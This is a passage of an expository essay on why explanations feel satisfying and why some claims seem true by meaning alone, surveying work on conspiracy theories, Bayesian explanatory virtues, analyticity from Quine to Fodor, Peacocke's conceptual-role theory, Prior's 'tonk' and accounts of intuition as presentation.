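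This result may not weaken Nguyen's argument much, because the argument requires only that people stop being curious about whether the explanation is correct. Ratings of general interest don't measure that. A believer in a conspiracy theory can be intensely curious about who did what while no longer asking whether there was a conspiracy.

Some sentences seem deep without explaining anything. In 2015, Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues asked people to rate the profundity of grammatical strings of impressive words, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", and many found them at least somewhat profound. *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Sepúlveda‐Páez, Leiva‐Bianchi and colleagues, found that people who are more receptive to such sentences also tend to report more paranormal and conspiracy beliefs and more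 faith in intuition. They tend to do worse on tests of verbal and numerical ability and on problems like the bat and the ball. But they also respond more favorably to mundane statements, so these studies may partly measure a general readiness to give high ratings.

### Explaining by purpose

Some habits of explanation, unlike a taste for jargon, favor particular contents. One is to explain things by what they are for. This is right for can openers and, in a sense that evolution justifies, for hearts, but wrong for much of nature. For example, trees do not produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people begin to favor explanations by function early in childhood and still favor them as adults for some subjects, including artifacts.

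In 2013, Deborah Kelemen and her colleagues tested whether scientific training removes the habit of explaining nature by purpose. They asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge whether such explanations were true, and gave some of them only a few seconds for each. The scientists under time pressure accepted more of the unwarranted explanations, although they remained accurate on control statements. The researchers concluded that people explain things by purpose by default, and that training suppresses this tendency but does not replace it.

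Alternatively, a hurried scientist might take "so that animals can breathe" to mean "with the result that animals can breathe", which would make the sentence true. The scientists' accuracy on the control statements shows that they weren't simply answering carelessly, but it doesn't rule out this charitable misreading. If Kelemen is right, the habit may contribute to the sense that the world as a whole must exist for some purpose, and it would do so whether or not the world has one.

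### Explaining by inner nature

If asked why people drink orange juice at breakfast, most of us would probably mention its fresh, tangy taste. We are less likely to think of the history of advertising by fruit growers. In 2014, Andrei Cimpian and Erika Salomon proposed that people often explain patterns by features of the things involved, and called this tendency the *inherence heuristic*.

On this account, when people wonder why a pattern exists, they search memory quickly and use what comes to mind first. Facts about the things themselves, such as the taste of the juice, come to mind more easily than facts about history or outside circumstances. People assemble these facts into a plausible story and, if it satisfies them, stop looking. The pattern then seems to follow from what the things are like, so a custom that might easily have been different can come to seem natural, or even inevitable.

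This is one of the few psychological accounts that address why a claim might seem *necessary*. It also predicts the mistake of treating conventions as facts about the nature of things.

In a commentary published with the proposal, Sandeep Prasada objected that features can belong to a kind of thing in more than one way, and only some of these ways make a pattern seem inevitable. Most people would say that a dog has four legs because it is a dog, and that something is wrong with a dog that has three. Sharks' nature also leads some of them to attack swimmers, but nobody thinks a shark that leaves swimmers alone is defective. Both explanations cite the animal's nature, so a preference for inner features cannot explain the difference. People must already have some idea of which features go with being a dog, and that looks more like knowledge of a concept than a by-product of quick recall.

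### Parts of a good explanation

Some of the preferences that make explanations satisfying may have a rational basis, even though satisfaction has looked like a poor guide so far. People also prefer explanations that fit the facts, connect them and make few assumptions. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020) argue in *From Probability to Consilience* that these preferences correspond to parts of a calculation in probability theory.

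Bayes' rule says that the probability of an explanation *E*, given some facts *x*, is proportional to the probability *E* had beforehand multiplied by the probability of the facts if *E* is true. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo divide the sum as follows, where *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the separate facts:

log P(*E* | *x*) = descriptiveness + co-explanation + prior considerations + a constant

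- **Descriptiveness** is how well the explanation predicts each fact taken separately: log P(*x*₁ | *E*) + log P(*x*₂ | *E*) + …
- **Co-explanation** is how much better it predicts the facts together than it would if they were unrelated: log [P(*x* | *E*) / (P(*x*₁ | *E*) × P(*x*₂ | *E*) × …)].
- **Simplicity** is one of the prior considerations. It measures how straightforward the explanation is, for example by how few causes or assumptions it needs.

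Suppose two colleagues, Ann and Bob, both arrive late one morning. One hypothesis is coincidence, with each of them late one day in eight, independently of the other. Another is a plot in which a rival secretly delays both of them one day in eight, and they are otherwise on time. The plot requires five further independent conditions, each with a probability of one half, such as the rival having a motive, having the means and having kept the secret. Logarithms are to base 2, so each point is a factor of two.

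| | Coincidence | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | −6 | −6 |
| Co-explanation | 0 | +3 |
| Simplicity | 0 | −5 |
| Total | −6 | −8 |
| Total if co-explanation counts double | −6 | −5 |

Ann has a 1/8 chance of being late on either hypothesis, and so does Bob, which gives −3 for each. If the lateness is a coincidence, the chance that both are late is 1/64, the product of the separate chances. If there is a plot, the chance is 1/8, which is eight times higher, so the plot gains three points. It loses five points for its five extra assumptions. Coincidence is therefore two points ahead, which makes it four times as probable as the plot.

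Someone who gives co-explanation twice its proper weight reaches the opposite conclusion, that the plot is twice as probable as coincidence. This person is right that the plot connects the two late arrivals and hasn't made up any facts, but gives the connection too much weight.

### How conspiracy theories satisfy

Wojtowicz and DeDeo think many conspiracy theories appeal to people through this kind of imbalance. These theories explain odd details that the official story does not, and they link events that otherwise seem unrelated. But they need more and more assumptions about who was involved and how they have kept it quiet. In *Making Sense of Explanations* (Kish, 2021), Wojtowicz compares these theories to junk food, which satisfies a taste for salt, fat and sugar but lacks other nutrients.

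A theory with many hidden steps may not seem complicated to its believers. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, found that when people choose between causal explanations, they prefer the one with fewer unexplained causes, even if it has more causes overall. For example, a patient's fatigue and weight loss could be due to insomnia and a poor appetite that arose separately, or to depression that caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite. The depression explanation has three causes instead of two, but only one of them is unexplained. A secret plot can likewise involve many steps but only one unexplained cause.

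Connecting facts can legitimately count in an explanation's favour. If Ann and Bob are both late again the next morning, the plot gains another three points and becomes twice as probable as coincidence, even with every part of the score weighted properly. Some conspiracies are real, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo acknowledge. But a more ordinary common cause may do better still. If roadworks on a bridge would delay both colleagues as often as a plot would, and need only two extra assumptions, the roadworks explanation stays three points ahead of the plot however many mornings go by, because both connect the facts equally well.

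The calculation shows why the qualities people value in explanations can be signs of truth, but not that people weigh those qualities correctly or do a similar calculation themselves. People also do not always favor explanations that connect more things. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe an experiment about a woman who paints her nails in the shower. Participants tended to prefer the explanation that she is afraid of staining an antique rug to the explanation that she is obsessive-compulsive, which would also predict many habits that nobody has observed.

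The split between descriptiveness and co-explanation also depends on how one describes the facts. Wojtowicz and DeDeo imagine doctors who record the difference between temperature and blood oxygen instead of recording each separately. A theory linking the two measurements would then score lower on co-explanation and higher on descriptiveness, with the same total. So an explanation might seem more or less unifying because of the concepts someone uses, even though the evidence for it hasn't changed.

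### Reasons for what could not be otherwise

This framework compares explanations by how probable they make the facts. It is of little use in mathematics, because a theorem could not have been false given the axioms. Yet mathematicians ask why theorems are true and find some proofs more explanatory than others. Kardeş and DeDeo (2025) suggest in *Explaining Necessary Truths* that in such cases the sense that there is a reason comes from the search for the answer.

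They use logic puzzles with exactly one solution. One of them, put into words, asks which of four people come to dinner, given these conditions:

1. At least one of the four stays away.
2. If Ann and Bob come, so does Dee.
3. If Cal comes, so does Ann.
4. If Cal and Dee come, so does Bob.
5. If Dee comes, so does Cal.
6. Cal or Dee comes, or both do.

The quickest solution starts with the fact that Cal comes whether or not Dee does. Cal comes by condition 5 if Dee comes, and by condition 6 if she doesn't. Ann must then come too, by condition 3. If Bob also came, Dee would have to come, and nobody would be left to stay away. So Bob is absent, and condition 4 then rules out Dee. Someone who solves the puzzle this way will probably say that the answer is what it is *because* Cal has to come.

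Another solver might begin by guessing that Dee comes. That brings Cal, then Ann, then Bob, which breaks condition 1. After correcting the guess, this solver may explain the answer by saying that Dee can't come. Kardeş and DeDeo call this a fictitious contingency. The solver could have guessed differently, but the conditions ruled Dee out from the start.

To see whether their account was testable, Kardeş and DeDeo gave about 32,000 of these puzzles to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and asked it to name the variable that was the main reason for the solution. There were four variables, so random choices would pick any given one 25% of the time. The model named a variable 52% of the time when one condition settled it outright, and 36% of the time when the model had made and corrected a wrong assumption about it. Kardeş and DeDeo say these results are not evidence about people, and they plan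 experiments with students.

If the account holds for people, it would explain how a proof can leave a reader convinced but unsatisfied. A proof that checks every case shows that the theorem is true but has no step that makes the rest easy. The account would also mean that two people can give different reasons for the same necessary truth without either making a mistake. For example, the six conditions determine the guest list, but they don't make Cal's presence a better reason for it than Dee's absence.

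## Why some sentences seem true by meaning alone

It takes some work to see that Cal must come to dinner, and people who do the work in different ways may give different reasons. Nobody has to work out that bachelors are unmarried, and most people would give the same reason, that this is just what "bachelor" means. "The sky is blue" is about as obvious, but nobody would defend it that way, and they would instead tell a doubter to look up. So even a complete account of why sentences seem obvious would not explain why only some of the obvious ones seem true by meaning.

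Philosophers call a sentence *analytic* if its meaning alone makes it true, and *synthetic* if its truth also depends on how the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) compares "all pediatricians are doctors" with "all pediatricians are rich". Someone who understands both sentences can hardly doubt the first but may wonder whether the second is true.

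Seeming true by meaning is also more specific than seeming necessary. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1998), in *The Demise of Definitions, Part II*, points out that two has to be a prime number, but a person can have the concept of two without the concept of a prime. In contrast, it seems that a person must have the concept of being unmarried to have the concept of a bachelor.

### Two claims about a three-year-old

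*In Defense of a Dogma* (Grice and Strawson, 1956) illustrates the difference with two imaginary conversations. In one, a speaker says that a neighbor's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a technical part of mathematical logic. The listener first takes this to mean the child is bright. When the speaker insists on the literal claim, the listener doesn't believe it. But if the child then appeared, explained the theory and answered questions about it, the listener would have to admit the claim was true.

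In the other conversation, the speaker says that the neighbor's three-year-old is an adult. The listener again looks for a sensible interpretation, perhaps that the child is very mature or has stopped growing. If the speaker rejects all such interpretations and insists that the child is simply an adult, the listener no longer knows what the speaker is saying. Nothing about the child could prove the speaker right. At most, seeing the child might reveal what the speaker had meant by "adult".

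Grice and Strawson were replying to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who had argued a few years earlier that there is no real distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. According to a definition that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, a sentence is analytic if replacing its words with synonyms can turn it into a truth of logic. For example, "all pediatricians are doctors" becomes "all doctors who specialize in children are doctors" when we replace "pediatricians" with "doctors who specialize in children". The result is a truth of logic because it stays true whatever we substitute for its nonlogical words, as in "all cats that chase mice are cats". Quine objected that nobody had explained what makes two expressions synonyms without relying on some equally unclear notion, such as analyticity itself.

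Grice and Strawson thought Quine was asking too much. People can define "morally wrong" only with related terms such as "blameworthy", but few would call it meaningless. They also pointed out that people who use the terms "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree on how to apply them. Later philosophers, including Georges Rey in 1993, turned this into an argument about the best explanation:

1. People largely agree about which sentences seem true by meaning, and they extend this agreement to sentences that nobody has classified for them.
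2. The best explanation is that some sentences are true by meaning and that speakers can recognize them.
3. So some sentences are probably true by meaning.

Even Fodor, who rejects analytic truths, accepts that the intuitions exist and that they would support the conclusion if nothing else explained them. But agreement alone shows only that the sentences differ in some way. People who believed in witches presumably also agreed about new cases. Grice and Strawson themselves allowed that an attractive but mistaken theory of language might make some sentences appear to have a feature that no sentence has, though they thought establishing this would take a lot of argument. Anyone who wants to reject the second premise therefore needs another explanation of the intuitions.

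### Obviousness, learning and firm belief

In *Should We Trust Our Intuitions?*, Margolis and Laurence (2003) test Quine's several brief suggestions about why some sentences seem analytic, or true by meaning alone, against examples. One suggestion is that these sentences are just obvious. We could say that "everything is identical to itself" is true because of how we use the word "identical", but we could equally say that being identical to itself is an obvious feature of everything. The suggestion may be fair for this sentence, but it can't be the general explanation, because it is obvious that bricks are hard and that the sky is blue, and neither seems true by meaning.

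Quine also suggested that some sentences seem true by meaning alone because of how people learn the words in them. A child learns "bachelor" through its link with "unmarried man", and almost nothing else determines how people use the word. Students may learn "momentum" through the phrase "mass times velocity", but they soon connect the word with much else in physics, so physicists could revise the formula without seeming to change what the word means.

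Margolis and Laurence reply with the example of Columbus. People probably first hear of him as the man who discovered America, yet they easily understand the suggestion that someone else, perhaps a Viking, got there before him. Quine could answer that adults know other things about Columbus, so the name no longer depends on the discovery. But a child who knows only this one fact can presumably still understand the suggestion about the Viking.

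Quine's best-known suggestion is that people may mistake their reluctance to give up a belief for truth by meaning. He pictured beliefs as a web, with logic and mathematics near the center and reports of experience at the edge. People rarely give up a central belief because they would have to revise many others. This explanation works fairly well for Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, which can look like a definition of force because so much of mechanics relies on it.

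A belief's centrality doesn't explain well why "bachelors are unmarried" seems true by meaning, because very little depends on bachelors being unmarried. How firmly people hold a belief, central or not, doesn't seem to explain it either. People are as sure as they can be that others have minds and that the world has existed for more than a minute, yet neither of these seems true by meaning. Quine mentioned "there have been black dogs", which hardly anyone could be persuaded to give up. But it is easy to imagine a world that never had black dogs, whereas a married bachelor seems impossible even to imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the explanation for bachelors runs the other way, and that people refuse to give up the sentence because they think it states what "bachelor" means.

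### Only one way to tell

The philosopher Hilary Putnam accepted much of what Quine said but thought the concept of a bachelor was an exception. He proposed that a few concepts have only one *criterion*, or way of telling whether they apply. To find out whether Jones is a bachelor, we have to check whether he is an unmarried man. Putnam held that sentences stating such a criterion really are analytic, though of little interest. According to *Changing the subject* (Shapiro, 2018), Putnam thought Quine was wrong to deny the distinction between analytic sentences and others, but right that it has no significant role in philosophy or science, except perhaps in linguistics.

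Fodor objects that nobody can count criteria without already knowing which expressions mean the same. Whether "unmarried man" and "not married man" give one criterion for being a bachelor or two depends on whether they are synonyms, and Quine had questioned synonymy itself. Still, Fodor thinks Putnam's idea can explain why a sentence *seems* true by meaning. If people think the only way to tell that someone is a bachelor is to work out that he is unmarried, it will seem to them that nobody could have the concept of a bachelor without the concept of being unmarried. They mistake a fact about how to find something out for a fact about meaning, which Fodor calls "a sort of normal illusion".

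This account makes some good predictions. People usually recognize dogs by their looks, without first thinking of them as animals, so "dogs are animals" should seem less clearly true by meaning than "bachelors are unmarried". They recognize water by its taste or by the tap it came from, so "water is H₂O" should not seem true by meaning at all.

Fodor's account also fits the days of the week. "Tuesday comes just before Wednesday" seems true by meaning, but it is hard to say which word defines which. Tuesday might be defined as the second day of the week, or a week might be defined as seven days of which Tuesday is the second. If the intuition detected definitions, there should be an answer. Fodor's account doesn't require one, because people can work out that it is Tuesday from any of the other concepts in a small related group.

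However, there are many ways to spot a bachelor. Margolis and Laurence suggest looking for a ring on the man's finger, checking whether he lives alone, or asking him. These tests can go wrong, but so can identifying a dog by its looks. Wright (2002), in *Fodor's Epistemic Intuitions of Analyticity*, adds the example of a telemarketer whose boss provides a list of bachelors to call. If Smith is on the list, the telemarketer can conclude that he is a bachelor without thinking about marriage. Wright finds that knowing many such tests does not weaken the intuition that bachelors are unmarried by definition.

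Fodor can reasonably reply that we should count only ways of telling that don't depend on other ways. A bare ring finger suggests that a man is a bachelor only because it suggests that he is unmarried, and whoever drew up the telemarketer's list must have relied on some other test. By contrast, we can recognize a dog by its looks without first establishing that it is an animal.

But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to this version too. Doctors could probably once identify polio only by a set of symptoms that included paralysis. Other ways of telling, such as asking a doctor, depended on that one. Yet "all polio cases exhibit paralysis" did not seem analytic.

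Fodor could say that doctors expected to find other tests for polio. On his account, the intuition is strongest when people think that no other independent test *could* exist, and nobody expects a blood test for bachelors. That seems right, but it leaves open why nobody expects one. The natural answer is that people think being unmarried is what makes a man a bachelor, not just a sign that he is one. If so, this belief, rather than the number of tests, explains most of the intuition.

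### What makes something the thing it is

*Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) had already proposed that a sentence seems true by meaning when people firmly believe that it states what makes something the thing it is, and find this obvious without the help of any theory.

The account handles the earlier counterexamples. Being blue isn't what makes something the sky, and discovering America isn't what made Columbus the person he was. Being H₂O may well be what makes something water, but people needed chemistry to learn this. The account also allows for degrees, since some beliefs about the nature of things are more obvious than others.

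This explains which sentences stand out but not why people think *meaning* has anything to do with it, a problem Margolis and Laurence raised themselves in 2003. It may be obvious to people that being unmarried makes a man a bachelor, but that is a fact about bachelors, and people would need some further reason to treat it as a fact about the word "bachelor".

The Stanford entry illustrates the difficulty with two proposals. A doctor who proposes a new test for polio because of a better theory of the disease doesn't seem to be changing what "polio" means, but someone who proposes, for political reasons, that we call unmarried women bachelors does seem to be changing what "bachelor" means. It is hard to explain why people treat these proposals differently if we consider only their beliefs about diseases and bachelors, and not their beliefs about words.

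### Robot cats

To many people, "cats are animals" seems true by meaning until they hear Putnam's story in which we discover that the things we have always called cats are robots controlled from Mars. Some people say this would show that cats are not animals. Others say it would show that there are no cats, and some can't decide. Putnam thought that "not only will we still call them cats, they are cats". If he is right, "cats are animals" could turn out to be false, so it only seemed to be true by meaning.

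Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, tested how ordinary speakers respond to such stories, including the discovery that all cats are robots, or that cats do not purr and parasites in their fur make the noise. They concluded that people do not use words consistently in the way Putnam's view requires. One possible reason is that "there are no tigers" has two readings. If tigers turned out to be robots, the sentence would be true if it meant that no striped feline exists, and false if it meant that those creatures in the jungle do not exist. Other researchers dispute the conclusion and report experiments that favor Putnam. These studies examine how people would use a word after a discovery, not whether a sentence seems true by meaning beforehand.

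The story also leaves open whether cats are *necessarily* animals. *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?* (1990) notes that someone who thinks they are can read "cats might turn out to be robots" as a remark about what we know. This reading is puzzling, because we also seem to know that cats are not robots.

"Bachelors are unmarried" is harder to overturn with an imagined discovery than "cats are animals." Margolis and Laurence mention doubts about whether the Pope is a bachelor, but these count only against the claim that every unmarried man is a bachelor. If investigators found that all the men we call bachelors had secretly married, most people would probably say that we had been wrong to call them bachelors, not that bachelors had turned out to be married. So the robot cat example shows that a sentence can wrongly seem true by meaning, but not that every sentence that seems true by meaning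 is mistaken in this way.

### Borrowing the other side's explanation

None of these explanations fully accounts for the intuitions. On the face-value account, "bachelors are unmarried" seems true by meaning because it is true by meaning. Margolis and Laurence argue that this account is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain how speakers detect such truths. Unless people have a mysterious faculty that puts them in touch with facts about meaning, some psychological process must produce the intuition.

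Margolis and Laurence sketch two possible explanations. The first is that people have an unspoken theory of meaning. People constantly sort things into those that fit a concept and those that don't, and their sorting has patterns, such as never counting a married man as a bachelor. With this theory, they would attribute some of these patterns to the meaning of the word. The second is that people have a sense of which sentences are similar. They may find "bachelors are unmarried" more like "vixens are female" than like "grass is green", and when they learn the term "analytic", they apply it to sentences like the first two.

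Neither process requires any sentence to be true by meaning. People who rely on the unspoken theory would have the same intuitions even if it were mistaken. So a follower of Quine can accept whichever process the defenders of analytic truth propose, and explain the intuitions just as well without granting that any analytic truths exist. This also fills the gap in the 1999 account. People connect these sentences with meaning because they have a theory of meaning, whether or not the theory is true.

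Students usually learn the word "analytic" from a few examples and the phrase "true by meaning". They may then apply it to any sentence that resembles the examples, even if the resemblance has nothing to do with meaning. In that case, nobody would have intuitions about truth by meaning until philosophers taught them to describe their intuitions that way. Researchers could test this by asking people who have never studied philosophy how they know that pediatricians are doctors. The Stanford entry predicts that many would answer, unprompted, that they know it just from what the words mean. Such answers would show that the idea did not come from philosophers.

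Rey also based his case on verdicts about examples, such as that Smith lacks knowledge. Margolis and Laurence answer that reaching these verdicts is a kind of sorting, which psychologists already study. People may quickly recognize a bird by comparing it with a typical example, such as a robin, or by checking for features such as wings and a beak. When they think more slowly, they can draw on anything they know. None of this requires truths by meaning. In *Concepts and Conceptual Analysis*, from the same year, they also reject the philosopher Frank Jackson's claim that conceptual analysis is needed to explain how people categorize things and communicate.

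If the argument works, it removes one reason to believe that some sentences are true by meaning alone. It doesn't show that none are, and Margolis and Laurence say they are neutral on that question. Someone who denies that there are any still needs a separate argument, such as Quine's objection about synonyms, and has to answer Grice and Strawson's reply to it.

### Tomatoes and witches

A similar argument about vision would be hard to accept. Suppose Ann sees a tomato on a table. Psychologists can describe how her eyes and brain turn light into an experience of something red and round. A skeptic could accept every detail, deny that there is a tomato, and point out that Ann would have the same experience whenever her brain was in the same state. Most of us would still think her experience is good evidence of a tomato.

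One difference is that a full explanation of Ann's experience starts outside her head, with light reflected from the tomato. Without the tomato, she would normally have seen a bare table. By contrast, a full explanation of why villagers thought a neighbor was a witch does not include a witch. So the argument from 2003 succeeds if intuitions about bachelors resemble beliefs about witches in this respect, but is much weaker if they resemble seeing a tomato.

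Margolis and Laurence don't settle which case these intuitions resemble. The unspoken theory in their account begins with how people sort things, and a defender of truths by meaning can ask why people never count a married man as a bachelor. If the reason is that the meaning of "bachelor" excludes married men, then meaning helps cause the intuition, much as the tomato helps cause Ann's experience. Quine hoped to explain word use without appealing to meanings, but he relied on a behaviorist theory of language that Margolis and Laurence themselves regard as discredited.

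Fodor would object to a different step. He agrees that words have meanings but thinks they get them from reliable connections with things in the world, not with other words. On his view, "dog" means dog because dogs reliably cause people to think of dogs, and someone could have that concept without having the concept of an animal. Likewise, someone could have the concept of a bachelor without having the concept of being unmarried. So the defender must show not only that meanings help to explain how people sort things, but also that the meaning of "bachelor" includes being unmarried.

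Linguistics might provide evidence that some sentences are true by meaning alone, without depending on intuitions about analyticity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analyticity and Chomskyan Linguistics* describes how linguists explain judgments about grammar. English speakers reject "Who did John and kiss Mary?", although few could state the rule it breaks. Noam Chomsky and others attribute such judgments to a largely innate system in the speaker's brain. A skeptic who accepted this explanation could not deny that speakers have a grammar, because the grammar helps produce the judgments.

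Chomsky has sometimes suggested that the same system contains information about meaning. He thinks the language itself distinguishes "John killed Bill, so Bill is dead" from "John killed Bill, so John is dead". If a speaker's mental entry for "kill" includes the victim's death, and this entry produces the intuition that the first sentence must be true, Quine's followers can't accept the explanation without granting that some connections between words are a matter of meaning.

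They would not have to grant that the resulting sentences are true. Speakers can override their mental dictionary when they have good reason to, and the same Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that this could reconcile Putnam with his critics about the robot cats. The mental entry for "cat" might include being an animal, so that "cats are animals" seems true because of what "cat" means. If cats then proved to be robots, the sentence would still be false.

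## Does understanding a claim make its truth evident?

An entry in a person's mental dictionary could make "cats are animals" seem true even if the claim were false. But many philosophers think that someone who understands what "and" means, or what a circle is, can see that certain claims are true, and that the claims seem true for this reason. If they are right, minimal explanations miss the main cause, because they leave out the truth of the claim.

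Philosophers have given several accounts of how understanding a claim could make its truth evident. Christopher Peacocke holds that having a concept consists partly in finding certain inferences compelling. George Bealer holds that people who fully understand their concepts have reliable intuitions. Elijah Chudnoff and John Bengson hold that intuition presents a claim as true, much as sight presents a scene to the viewer.

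Understanding a claim is not always enough to see that it is true. *The Intellectual Given* (Bengson 2015) gives the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who notices that his taxi has the number 1729 and sees at once that this is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Anyone who knows what a cube is can understand the claim, but few people besides Ramanujan find it obvious. Philosophers who think that understanding a claim can reveal its truth therefore need to explain why it does so for some claims and not others.

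### Inferences that need no support

Peacocke's clearest example, from *A Study of Concepts* (1992), is "and". Three kinds of inference govern the word:

- From *p* together with *q*, infer "*p* and *q*".
- From "*p* and *q*", infer *p*.
- From "*p* and *q*", infer *q*.

Fodor's *Unpacking a dog* quotes Peacocke as saying that a person has the concept "and" only if they find certain inferences "primitively compelling", that is, compelling because of their form and without being derived from anything else. One such inference is from "it is raining and it is cold" to "it is raining". Someone who accepts the first but sees no reason to accept the second seems to mean something different by "and" than other people do, rather than to be wrong about the weather.

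Unlike accounts based on ease or repetition, this one explains why people accept such inferences in sentences they have never met. It also connects the compulsion with truth. Peacocke takes "and" to stand for whatever ensures that the three inferences never lead from truths to a falsehood. The first inference requires "*p* and *q*" to be true when both parts are true, and the other two require it to be false when either part is false. That covers every case, so the inferences determine what "and" contributes to the truth of a sentence. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truly Understood*, Peacocke later gave truth and reference an even larger role in explaining what it is to grasp a concept.

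Fodor asks how to tell which inferences belong to a concept. People who have the concept of a dog readily infer that a dog bath is a bath for dogs, but someone could have the concept without ever having thought of dog baths. Peacocke counts two concepts as different if replacing one with the other could turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. Fodor replies that it could be news that John understands that bachelors are unmarried men, but not that he understands that bachelors are bachelors. By Peacocke's test, "bachelor" and "unmarried man" would be different concepts, though Fodor thinks they are identical if any two concepts are. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2010) also questions whether we can separate the inferences that make up a concept from those that rest on factual beliefs, and argues that Peacocke's account is circular.

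These objections matter little for "and", since it is hard to think what else having that concept could involve. They matter more for "dog" or "knowledge", because there is no agreed list of the inferences a person must accept to have those concepts. Peacocke's account therefore explains why "if it is raining and cold, it is raining" seems true much better than it explains why Gettier's Smith seems to lack knowledge.

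### A connective that proves anything

In 1960, the logician Arthur Prior invented a word to show that rules of inference can go badly wrong. "Tonk" joins two sentences, as "and" does, and has two rules:

- From *A*, infer "*A* tonk *B*".
- From "*A* tonk *B*", infer *B*.

*The Meaning of Tonk* points out that the first of these is a rule for "or" and the second is a rule for "and". Each is harmless in its original place. Together they allow the following proof:

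1. Grass is green.
2. Grass is green tonk the moon is made of cheese. (From 1, by the first rule.)
3. The moon is made of cheese. (From 2, by the second rule.)

Any other sentence could replace the one about the moon, so a person who follows the rules can prove anything from any starting point. The rules specify exactly how to use "tonk", but using it that way is worthless. Anyone who thinks people are entitled to an inference just because it helps fix the meaning of a word has to explain why they aren't entitled to the inferences that fix the meaning of "tonk".

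The logician Nuel Belnap answered in 1962 that a new word must not allow us to prove anything new in the old vocabulary. Tonk fails this test because it allows us to derive sentence 3, which doesn't contain the word, from sentence 1, and we couldn't do that without tonk. The proof also relies on chaining the two steps together. As the philosopher Romero Rodríguez explains, Belnap saw that the rules might be acceptable in a logic that doesn't allow such chaining. But that logic would be of little use for ordinary reasoning, because people couldn't build on their earlier conclusions.

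Peacocke's theory offers another answer. Suppose *A* is true and *B* is false. The first rule is safe only if "*A* tonk *B*" is true, and the second is safe only if it is false. No meaning for "tonk" could make both inferences safe, so on this theory "tonk" has no meaning.

This answer separates "and" from "tonk", but not by how the inferences feel. People who grew up using "tonk" might find both steps compelling. They might get by if they used the word only in a few rituals and never chained the steps, and their inferences could feel exactly as ours do with "and". They would have to work through the possible cases to discover the difference.

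### What full understanding would guarantee

People can have beliefs about something they partly misunderstand. In an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a man thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, not realizing that arthritis affects only joints. Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, contrasts such partial understanding with full understanding, which has no errors or gaps, and tries to define full understanding by the intuitions it makes possible.

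Bealer considers someone who understands "polygon" except, perhaps, for whether it covers triangles and rectangles. The word might mean any closed figure with straight sides, or only one with five or more. Bealer thinks that if the person fully understands the word and is attentive and intelligent enough, asking them whether a triangle could be a polygon will produce the right intuition.

For harder questions, where a quick reaction is not enough, Bealer imagines a person who collects intuitions about many cases, looks for the theory that best organizes them, tests it against new cases, and then repeats the process. The person also acquires new concepts and becomes more intelligent. A verdict is *a priori stable* if, beyond some point, the person always reaches it through this process, however much their abilities and concepts improve, as long as they still understand the question in the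 same way.

On this definition, full understanding is the way of understanding a concept for which the process could reach every truth about which property the concept picks out, and for which every verdict the process stably reaches on that question is true.

The word "could" has a very broad meaning here. Bealer describes a tribe whose members fall into an irreversible coma and die whenever anything happens that might enable them to consider a certain question. By his definition, they can still fully understand the concepts involved, because it is enough that beings in the same position could *possibly* consider the question and get it right, even if the laws of nature prevent it.

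This definition guarantees that full understanding leads to the truth, but it leaves open whether anybody has full understanding. Bealer can answer that we have an ordinary idea of full understanding, since we can tell that the man with the sore thigh lacks it. But we can tell because doctors have settled how to use "arthritis", and no profession has similar authority over "knowledge" or "free choice". Bealer's account also deals mostly with where reflection would eventually lead, and less with why a claim seems true to someone who has just heard it and has had no time to collect cases.

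### Intuition as a kind of sight

Chudnoff (2011), in *What Intuitions Are Like*, compares intuition with sight, starting with two things a driver can learn by looking. When she looks at her car, she seems to see that it is red, and she also seems to see the redness that makes this true. When she looks at the speedometer, it seems to her that the car is moving at 60 miles an hour, but she sees only a display that indicates the speed. Chudnoff says an experience has *presentational phenomenology* for a claim when the claim seems true and the person also seems to be aware of something that makes it true.

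He thinks intuitions have this feature too. In his example, Albert at first has no opinion about whether every diameter of a circle divides it into matching halves. He imagines a circle with some diameters drawn across it and thinks about folding it along them. Suddenly the claim appears true to him, and this seems to come from his awareness of what circles and diameters are. Chudnoff (2010) argues in *The nature of intuitive justification* that the way such experiences feel gives people some justification for belief.

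In *Intuition in Philosophical Inquiry*, Bengson thinks Chudnoff's requirement is too strict. People find it obvious that killing for fun is wrong while having no idea what, if anything, makes it wrong. Many intuitions about knowledge are similar. Bengson requires only that an intuition present its content as true, which a hope does not do. He compares two people who picture the same pair of triangles, with two sides and the angle between them equal. One sees that the triangles must match completely, while the other merely entertains the idea because a teacher suggested it. Their mental images may be identical, but the claim appears true only to the first person.

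Bengson also makes a stronger proposal that would rule out a minimal explanation. He holds that when an intuition is correct, and not by accident, the fact itself is part of the intuition. If so, the fact that the triangles match is part of the person's intuition that they match.

Critics doubt that the comparison with sight is very informative. Manning, reviewing Chudnoff's later book on intuition, accepts that perception sometimes makes us seem aware of what makes a claim true, but regards the same claim about intuition as very controversial. Manning also thinks the rest of the book depends on that claim about intuition. Deutsch (2019) complains that Bengson never gives "presentation" a clear meaning, so nobody can assess whether intuitions are presentations.

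Deutsch's complaint seems a little harsh, because the examples of the hope and the triangles do convey a difference, though only in how things appear. We can explain how a tomato produces its own visual appearance, but neither philosopher's description of intuition offers a comparable explanation for circles. Albert's imagined folding may partly explain why the claim about circles seems true to him, and psychologists could study that process without assuming that he is in touch with circularity.

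### A principle that seemed evident and was false

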